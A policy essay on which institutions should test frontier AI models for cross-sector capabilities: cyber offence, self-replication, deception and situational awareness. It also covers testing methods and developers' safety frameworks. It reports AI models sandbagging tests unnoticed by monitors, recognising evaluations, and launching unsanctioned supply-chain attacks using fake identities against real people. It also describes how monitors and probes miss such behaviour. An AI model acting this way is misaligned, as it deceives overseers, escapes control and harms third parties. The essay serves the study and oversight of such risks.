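# Who should evaluate AI capabilities that belong to no single sector

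## Why some AI capabilities fall outside every regulator's remit

A general-purpose AI model is a single system that many organisations adapt to many tasks. The same model can draft a loan letter, summarise a patient's notes and write code for a power station, and its developer may know nothing of these uses. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models. Most countries oversee risky technology industry by industry, with one agency licensing medicines, another supervising banks and another overseeing the electricity grid. Frontier models fit this arrangement badly because some of their abilities could do harm in any industry, and no industry's regulator has the job of checking for them. Governments have given different, mostly partial answers to the question of who should check.

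The difficulty is fairly new, because for years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, regulators dealt with AI systems that each did one job, such as scoring credit applicants or screening tenants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) describe the change in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. A task-specific system learns from examples with known right answers, so a tester can hold some examples back and count the system's mistakes on them. A general-purpose model is trained on a much less specific task, typically filling in missing words across a vast body of text, and what it learns is also useful for tasks nobody trained it to do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists three risks of these models that task-specific systems do not carry: real help towards weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capability,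 and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

### Four capabilities without a home industry

Situational awareness is a model's ability to reason about itself and its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the international report of that name, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use, and they change their behaviour accordingly.

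The *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's Code of Practice defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Developers can use the Code, which is voluntary, to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter's drafters were thinking particularly of a model that notices a test and deliberately does badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a model could recognise a test of its hacking skill and fail on purpose, leading its developer to set up weaker security than the model's real skill requires. This kind of deception depends on situational awareness, though a model could have that awareness and never deceive anyone.

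Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself to another machine and keep running there without human help. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone or anything with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that bypasses its developer's internal security and moves its weights to an unmonitored server.

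Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it, and cyber-offence uplift is how much better they can attack computer systems. For example, a model gives considerable uplift to an amateur who can write a working attack only with its help. In *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, called the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a sea change in the risks to critical infrastructure, including the power grid. The word "uplift" fits less well when a model attacks on its own, and the EU Code uses the broader phrase "offensive cyber capabilities".

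All four appear, in slightly different words, among the fourteen model capabilities the Code lists as possible sources of large-scale risk. None of the four entries mentions an industry.

### The basic terms of testing

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Propensity is how often the model does something of its own accord when it could do otherwise. The EU Code lists deception as both a capability and a propensity. That seems right, since a model that can lie fluently but almost never does poses a different problem from one that lies often and badly.

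Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability during a test, with better prompts, software tools, extra training or more computing time. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type in a security benchmark, but the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt once other researchers had given it better tools. A test therefore establishes only a lower bound on a model's ability, and an institution that elicits poorly may call a dangerous model harmless. For this reason the EU Code calls on developers to match the elicitation that likely misusers could manage, as the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation, notes in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

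### A bank, a hospital and a power company

A regulator's powers usually cover a product, a use or an industry, but a model has the four capabilities before anyone puts it to use.

Suppose an American bank, hospital and power company all rely on the same frontier model. The bank's staff use it to help assess loans, the hospital offers patients a symptom adviser that a software firm built on it, and the power company uses it to plan maintenance. Each application has a regulator with authority over it, and each regulator does its work well.

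In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It advises large banks to understand a vendor's model, including its design, development data and performance, and to keep checking that it remains fit for purpose. But the agencies define "model risk" as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A footnote also excludes generative AI (which produces content) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks in many steps) because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the agencies plan to request information about these tools and that a bank's general risk-management duties still cover them. Those duties, however, concern how the bank controls a tool such as its loan assistant.

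The symptom adviser comes under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA considers a product's intended use when deciding how closely to oversee it. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. The consultancy Innolitics (2026) quotes the paper's governing principle in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*: the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." Testing should examine the finished device as patients will use it, not the underlying model alone.

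The tests the FDA has in mind would check whether the adviser recognises an emergency, whether a user can talk it out of its permitted scope, and whether a device that takes actions stops for a human before an irreversible step. The last test comes closest to the four capabilities, but it concerns behaviour inside a medical product. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) that some AI agents may not count as devices. The FDA also suggested that developers could describe their models to it in a confidential file. Filing would be voluntary and, according to the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026), would not authorise the model for any use. The FDA presented all of these ideas for discussion and left open whether its existing legal powers would cover them.

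Power companies answer to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which is concerned with the reliability of the bulk electric system. FERC approved a revised cyber security standard for the grid in March 2026 on reliability grounds. In July 2026 it ordered new standards for data centres. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) explains that data centres are so large, and so sensitive to changes in voltage and frequency, that they can affect the running of the grid. FERC treats a data centre that houses a frontier model as an electrical load and does not consider what the model can do.

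Now suppose that the model, given the right tools, could obtain a copy of its own weights, rent a server and start itself up there. None of the three regulators would find out. The bank has probably cut its loan assistant off from the open internet, so an examiner who tested the assistant for self-copying would correctly find that it failed, but would not learn whether the same model could succeed with an open connection. The weights usually sit with the developer or its cloud provider, and neither a bank examiner nor a device reviewer has a remit there. The developer may have run the test itself, but no regulator in the example has a duty to run it or to ask for the result. All three could therefore evaluate their own applications correctly and still leave this capability of the model unexamined.

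Sector rules mostly begin to apply when a company sells a product or puts it to use, but a frontier model can do harm before it has a customer in any industry. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, an August 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press, cites disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties' systems during testing.

Other jurisdictions share this problem to different degrees. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that Britain told its existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use. That approach left a similar gap in oversight. The EU has made general-purpose models a separate legal category and placed extra duties on the developers of the most advanced ones.

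### Whether anyone should examine the model at all

Wang and colleagues would leave most of the work to those who regulate specific uses of AI. A model that writes children's stories, legal documents and software raises different concerns in each use, and a rule meant to cover all of them can be based on little except technical measurements, such as the computing power used in training. They argue that the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They also doubt model-level testing, because benchmark performance is a poor guide to what happens when people use a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that safety is not an inherent property that can be measured in isolation, and that testing a model reveals very little about the overall safety of a product that uses it.

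This argument is persuasive for biased hiring, bad medical advice, and probably most of what goes wrong with AI in daily life. It is weaker for the four capabilities. Wang and colleagues themselves accept rules aimed at the technology when rules aimed at uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms, all at once. Autonomous replication looks like a good candidate, since a model that has copied itself elsewhere has no deployer whose use anyone could regulate. Offensive cyber capability comes close, because hacking is already a crime but prosecution comes after the damage. Deception is harder to classify, because the harm from a false statement depends so much on who believes it and where, and a sector regulator's knowledge of its own industry is very useful for judging that.

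Testing a model also does not commit anyone to regulating it. A government could accept every argument against regulating models and still want to know whether a particular model can copy itself.

### Mandate gaps and capacity gaps

A hazard can go unexamined because no institution has the legal duty or power to examine it (a mandate gap), or because the institution responsible lacks the staff, access, computing power, security clearance or money to do so (a capacity gap). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* makes much the same distinction, treating the scope of regulators' powers separately from their technical capability.

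A regulator needs both technical expertise and legal authority to evaluate AI, and gaining one does not supply the other. If the FDA hired fifty machine-learning engineers, it would test medical devices better but would still have no authority over a model used by a bank. If Congress gave the FDA that authority but no engineers, the agency would be unable to carry out its new duty.

In 2025, the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose models, had a law to enforce but too few people to enforce it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* published a statement alongside it calling for the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the AI Act to grow to 200. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as an example to follow, and remarked that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The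 institute had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind through head-hunting, unusually high government pay and fast hiring.

The kinds of expertise needed are also rarely found in the same institution. In a report on American preparedness, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that government is trying to catch up. It also found that these companies lack expertise in national security.

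### Five questions and six candidates

Others have tried to sort out who should do what. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, propose nine criteria, among them specialised skill, security clearance, urgency, incentives, model access and cost. Their subject is the design of tests more than the running of them, though they concede that the two blur, since an evaluator may need to know how someone built a test in order to interpret the result. *Public vs Private Bodies*, which draws on nine auditing regimes, recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require a look inside the model. For comparing whole institutions, five questions cover most of this ground:

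- Access: can the institution use the model before release, in the versions and to the depth that the test requires?
- Expertise: does it have people who can elicit a model's full ability, and people who know the hazard itself?
- Independence: is it free of the developer's money and control? The EU Code's drafters set a strict standard here, ruling out any financial, operational or management dependence.
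- Legal authority: can it compel a developer to hand over a model for testing, and can it act on a bad result?
- Public accountability: does it answer to a legislature, a court or the public for what it tests and what it concludes?

An evaluator can be independent without being accountable, though the two are easily confused. A private charity, for example, may have no obligations to any developer but answer only to its donors.

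Six kinds of institution could plausibly do the testing. Developers already do most of it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 published model reports and found that 68% were internal. AI safety institutes are technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, though the lawyer Whittaker notes that the first few have no regulatory powers. Security agencies protect a state's networks and secrets, and they hold classified knowledge of how capable attackers work. Sector regulators have legal powers, each within its own industry. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo, are non-government organisations separate from the developers that test models or review developers' safety claims. The sixth kind is a public body with legal power over the model itself, such as the European Commission under the AI Act. The Future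 of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

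## What a tester needs in order to measure these capabilities

The four capabilities have rather different testing requirements, and which of these institutions could do the testing depends on those requirements. A tester can measure hacking skill by giving a model a network to break into. Deception is harder to measure because the tester has to work out whether a wrong answer was deliberate, usually by reading the model's reasoning.

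The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested frontier models since November 2023, has produced one of the fullest public records of such tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 systems. AISI staff used automatically marked question sets, agent tasks in which a model uses software tools to work through many steps alone, and studies comparing people with and without a model's help. They normally ran each task ten times per model and averaged the success rates. They did not name the models, so the results show how the frontier has progressed but do not rank developers.

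### Offensive cyber capability

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag task. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security weakness, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a human would need. In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later they solved 50% on average, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could solve any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. AISI also measured the length of task, in human working time, that models could complete half the time. That length was doubling roughly every eight months, so a reassuring result soon goes out of date.

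A cyber range is a more realistic test, in which the model has to carry out a long series of steps to take over a simulated network of many computers. In 2025 models still did badly at this. One range had nine flags to capture. Of the first three, models were getting better at capturing the easiest but rarely captured the other two.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency. The hardest is Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as an imitation of a corporate network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra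 solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was watching the test network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The result is therefore strong evidence of the model's skill but much weaker evidence of what a customer could do with the public version.

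There is no agreed score at which a cyber result becomes a warning. Completing a well-defended cyber range without help would be a reasonable threshold. OpenAI uses its own, which it calls the critical threshold, and concluded that Astra had crossed it. Among other things, the model had built an attack that, when a web browser opened a file, broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

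A tester needs the model without its safeguards, because a filter that blocks an attack also prevents the tester from seeing whether the model could have carried it out. AISI depends on developers' goodwill for this access, since it has no legal power to compel them to share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The tester also needs threat intelligence, meaning knowledge of how real attackers and defences work. AISI argued after its first year that state bodies are uniquely able to bring national security information into tests, and some cyber benchmarks are classified.

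A tester needs ample computing power. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve. The same year, it reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, faster than before.

Finally, the tester needs full logs of what the model did, because a score alone does not show whether the model completed a task with the skill the tester meant to measure or by a shortcut. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart argue that completing a task conclusively establishes that a model has the capability, but a model that took a shortcut has shown only that it can complete that task.

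### How much a model helps a person

A range measures what a model does alone. To measure uplift, a tester sets the same task for two groups of people, one with the model and one without, and records each group's success rate. The tester can then divide the first group's rate by the second's (relative uplift) or subtract the second's from the first's (absolute uplift). When a tester compares two results, one can show more relative uplift while the other shows more absolute uplift.

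In an invented example, 1 of every 1,000 amateurs who try to break into a power company's network succeeds without a model, and 5 succeed with one. Of every 1,000 who try to break into a small shop's network, 400 succeed without the model and 600 with it.

| Target | Without model | With model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 times | 0.4 percentage points |
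| Shop | 40% | 60% | 1.5 times | 20 percentage points |

A tester should publish both success rates, because the ratio alone would make the power company look like the main problem, while the difference alone would point to the shop. Four extra break-ins at power companies might still do more harm than 200 at shops, and someone who knows the electricity grid has to judge whether they would.

A biology uplift result published by AISI shows how easily readers can misjudge a ratio. Non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times the chance. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the internet group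 had succeeded, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%, with a confidence interval from about 41% to 66%. The model would then have added 34 percentage points. If we suppose instead that only 1% had succeeded, the same ratio would have raised the rate to about 4.5%, a gain of less than four points.

Studies like this need volunteers, weeks or months and, in biology, sometimes a laboratory, so a tester cannot easily repeat them for each new model. A tester also learns less from a human study once a model can attack alone. An amateur with no chance of breaking into Zero Energy unaided would succeed about as often as GPT-6.2 Astra does by itself if they somehow obtained the model without its safeguards.

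### Autonomous replication

AISI tests self-copying with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. It divides replication into stages: a model would have to obtain its weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machine and stay there. In one task, the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider. The score is the average success rate.

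On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 scored below 5%, and by summer 2025 two frontier models had passed 60%. AISI found the models strongest at the early stages of replication (obtaining money and computing power) and weaker at copying themselves and keeping access to the new machine. It judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. Models have become much better at long tasks since then, so current models would probably score at least 60%.

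A model with an average score of 60% may succeed in copying itself much less often than that. If it succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6^4). The real rate could be lower, because the model would also have to avoid notice, or higher, because an agent can often retry a failed step. Success at the late stages, or one complete run, is therefore a stronger warning than a rising average.

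Other researchers have tried to test the whole process. *SOCK* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which a model working at a command line has to replicate and persist. Eight frontier models attempted its tasks, and 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task (65%) succeeded. This is close to AISI's figure, but the tasks differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

A tester has to build simulated versions of the bank, the cloud provider and the target machine, because letting a model rent a real server and start itself up there would be irresponsible. The tester must also isolate these simulations from the internet and from the developer's real weights. It has to pay for many runs as well. Testing one model on eleven tasks, with ten attempts at each, takes 110 runs, and trying better tools or prompts takes more.

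### Deception

The best-developed tests of deception measure sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Testers instruct a model to do badly on dangerous tasks and its best on harmless ones, then check whether their monitoring detects the underperformance. AISI confirmed in 2025 that models could sandbag subtly when told to, even models several generations behind the frontier.

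AISI tried two kinds of detector. One is a monitor that reads the model's answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. The other is a probe, a small program trained to recognise signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model that was using tools. AISI suggested that monitors have difficulty distinguishing deliberate failures from unintentional mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks.

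To measure the propensity to underperform unprompted, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models that had decided to do so. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. That finding no longer holds for the newest models. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that the model had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, in which a tester attacks a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

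A model can also deceive people while doing something else. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would, without being asked, carry out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model's only instruction was to complete a cyber security evaluation. Other language models simulated everything it interacted with, so its actions had no real effects. AISI had turned off the model's cyber classifiers, which are filters that block misuse.

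*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports the share of runs in which each model completed an attack on a software project outside its task. The share was 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, which was run on a smaller set of tests. Astra typically invented identities to submit its malicious code for human review, and sometimes used other fake accounts to post support for the code. It often requested permission first, but the only reply it received was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

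AISI then reran the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack, stating more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). Clearer instructions evidently help a lot, but the remaining 8% seems more worrying than the original 29.2%, because the model was much less likely to have misunderstood what its testers wanted in those four runs. None of these percentages estimates how often the model would attack in ordinary use, because AISI had designed the scenarios to find this behaviour and the filters were off.

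Testers need to watch what a model does, because its answers about an action may not match its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an Anthropic model that had tried to attack the maintainer of a real software project during an AISI test. The researchers took the model's own summary of its work so far, added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, the model, when asked directly, usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

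The investigation needed cooperation that few outsiders get. AISI had the models' full chain of thought and could run the models with the filters off, and Anthropic let a few researchers read the unredacted transcripts under agreed terms. A tester with only a public version of the model and its final answers could have counted attacks, but would have learned little about the reasoning behind them.

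### Situational awareness

Tests of situational awareness mostly measure one part of it, whether a model can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that uses transcripts from real deployments and from the evaluations that developers report when they release a model. It scores how reliably each model recognises evaluations and how recognisable each evaluation is. Testers can use the second score to find the tests that most need rebuilding.

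Testers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe trained on this activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore carried some information about whether they were in a test, though a probe cannot show that a model acts on that information.

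A broader test lets an agent explore. In April 2026 AISI described running the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on AISI's research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified it by name, inferred who a human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

The clearest warning is when a model recognizes tests so often that testers can no longer interpret their other results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one such case, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned too often that it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their analysis for a similar reason.

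These tests need little threat intelligence and less computing power than a cyber range. They need realistic records of ordinary use for comparison, and developers hold most of those. Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which the developer of a closed model has to grant.

### What a failed test can prove

A model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task may still be able to do it. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30, which is at least 5% for any p up to about 9.5%. So a tester who sees 0 successes in 30 attempts can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 30 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

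If a model fails all ten of the attempts AISI usually allows per task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 straight failures. At $50 a run, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success on Zero Energy, that many runs would cost about $15,000. A government or a large company could afford this, but no one could recruit volunteers for an uplift study on that scale for each new model.

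The formula also works in reverse. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Repetition does not correct a fault that all the runs share, such as the setup error in Zero Energy.

Running a test thirty times does not correct for weak elicitation, because poor tools handicap every attempt. AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's prompts and tools, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version also had to process only about 13% as much text as an unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate. AISI acknowledged that its published results may understate what models can do, because it often could not give them extra training, did not use the maximum computing power and did not always build special tools.

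Test recognition is harder to correct for, because it can push a result in either direction. A model may behave unusually well if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 carried out no attacks in the experiment with the edited summaries, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it was in an alignment test. But a model may behave worse if it believes that its surroundings are simulated and nobody would get hurt. AISI said this might explain some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks.

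Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has described its situation as a simulation, because that description can be wrong. The Anthropic model that attacked a real maintainer had also reasoned, wrongly, that its target was simulated. Good behaviour calls for more caution. In a September 2026 change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

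### Containing the model

The attack on the real maintainer happened during a routine AISI evaluation in late July 2026. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both choices were common in frontier testing.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). According to OpenAI, one of Sol's two actions was an attempt to make a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, but the setup did not work.

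The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation itself had no monitoring. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI later found that errors in the task prompt had led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Neither fully explains what happened, since in some runs the agent had all it needed to solve the task as intended.

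AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and spent the next two months on security, with help from the NCSC. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its testing after three changes:

- Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and finer network controls limit where an agent can go.
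- New monitoring follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, so they limit the possible damage in advance and check that the intended solution works.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. OpenAI adopted similar measures for its work on Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted networks and stronger protection for the model's weights. It paused internal work that did not yet have these measures in place.

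Containment makes tests less realistic. A model cut off from the internet lacks tools that a real attacker would have. A full simulation is safest, but it gives the model more chances to notice that its surroundings are fake. A good tester therefore has to build an environment that is both sealed and convincing, which takes skilled engineers and a good deal of money. AISI had the engineers and the money, and its agents still acted against real people for three days before anyone noticed. An institution without secure networks and live monitoring should not run the more dangerous of these tests, however much independence or legal power it has.

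The four capabilities make different demands on a tester:

| Requirement | Cyber-offence uplift | Autonomous replication | Deception | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | Essential | Essential where filters would block a stage | Needed when the scenario involves hacking | Rarely needed |
| Reasoning, logs or internal activity | Logs, to catch cheating | Logs, to see which stage failed | Full reasoning essential; internal activity for probes | Reasoning and internal activity; records of real use for comparison |
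| Threat intelligence | Essential for realistic targets | Useful for realistic identity checks and cloud services | Useful for some scenarios | Little |
| Computing power | High | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Time | Weeks to elicit full ability; longer for studies with people | Long, to build stand-in services | Long, to read and interpret transcripts | Moderate, with frequent updates |
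| Secure facilities | Essential | Essential | Essential if the model can use real tools | Needed if an agent explores a real system |

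## Developers testing their own models

Developers already meet most of these requirements. They have access to the model's full reasoning and internal activity, a version without safeguards, records of how people use the model, and a great deal of computing power. They also run most of today's evaluations. The obvious worry is that they make money when a model passes.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but some American states now require large developers to publish one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models Google DeepMind builds, are more recent than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026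 that it would revise its framework.

### From choosing a risk to publishing a report

A developer starts by choosing which risks to look for. Google looks for risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic tracks chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research.

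The company then sets a threshold for each risk, a level of ability that obliges it to act. Google defines its Critical Capability Levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if nobody took precautions. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that a developer make a strong argument that the model is safe.

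Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations before it first releases a new model outside the company, and it tries to give the model the tools and computing power that real users would add. It also sets an alert level to warn staff that a model may reach the threshold before the next full assessment. Google repeats the full assessment for later versions of a model only if its own staff judge that the model has improved enough to undermine their earlier reasoning.

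OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra shows some of the work involved. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had been trained on material from the test. Staff so built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, all made public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

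Google then judges how much risk remains once its safeguards are in place, taking into account how well they work, how widely it will release the model and what rival models can already do. It admits that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If a model has reached a critical level, Google also writes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable.

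After testing, someone at the company must decide whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and does not say who sits on it.

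Publication is the last step. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and shows the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. It has committed to a full outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long report on the model's tests and safeguards. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk to public safety that its safeguards do not address.

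### What the frameworks leave out

The three companies cover the four cross-sector capabilities very unevenly.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence uplift | No threshold | High and Critical thresholds | Critical level |
| Autonomous replication | No threshold of its own | Research topic, no threshold | No threshold; security measures also guard against a model copying itself out |
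| Deception | Part of the threshold for sabotage | Sandbagging is a research topic, no threshold | "Stealth" is part of a lower, tracked level |
| Situational awareness | No threshold; mentioned as a problem for testing | No threshold | Part of the same tracked level as stealth |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on an internal group's advice | An unnamed governance function |

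Of the three companies, only Google has a level for situational awareness. A model reaches it when it is good enough at discovering and using details of its surroundings, and at getting around basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". None of the companies has a separate threshold for autonomous replication, although models have improved rapidly on AISI's replication tests. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of risks, which probably narrows the gap.

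Leaving a capability out of a developer's framework creates much the same problem as leaving it out of a regulator's remit. The developer could add the capability at any time, but no one outside the company chose which capabilities the framework covers.

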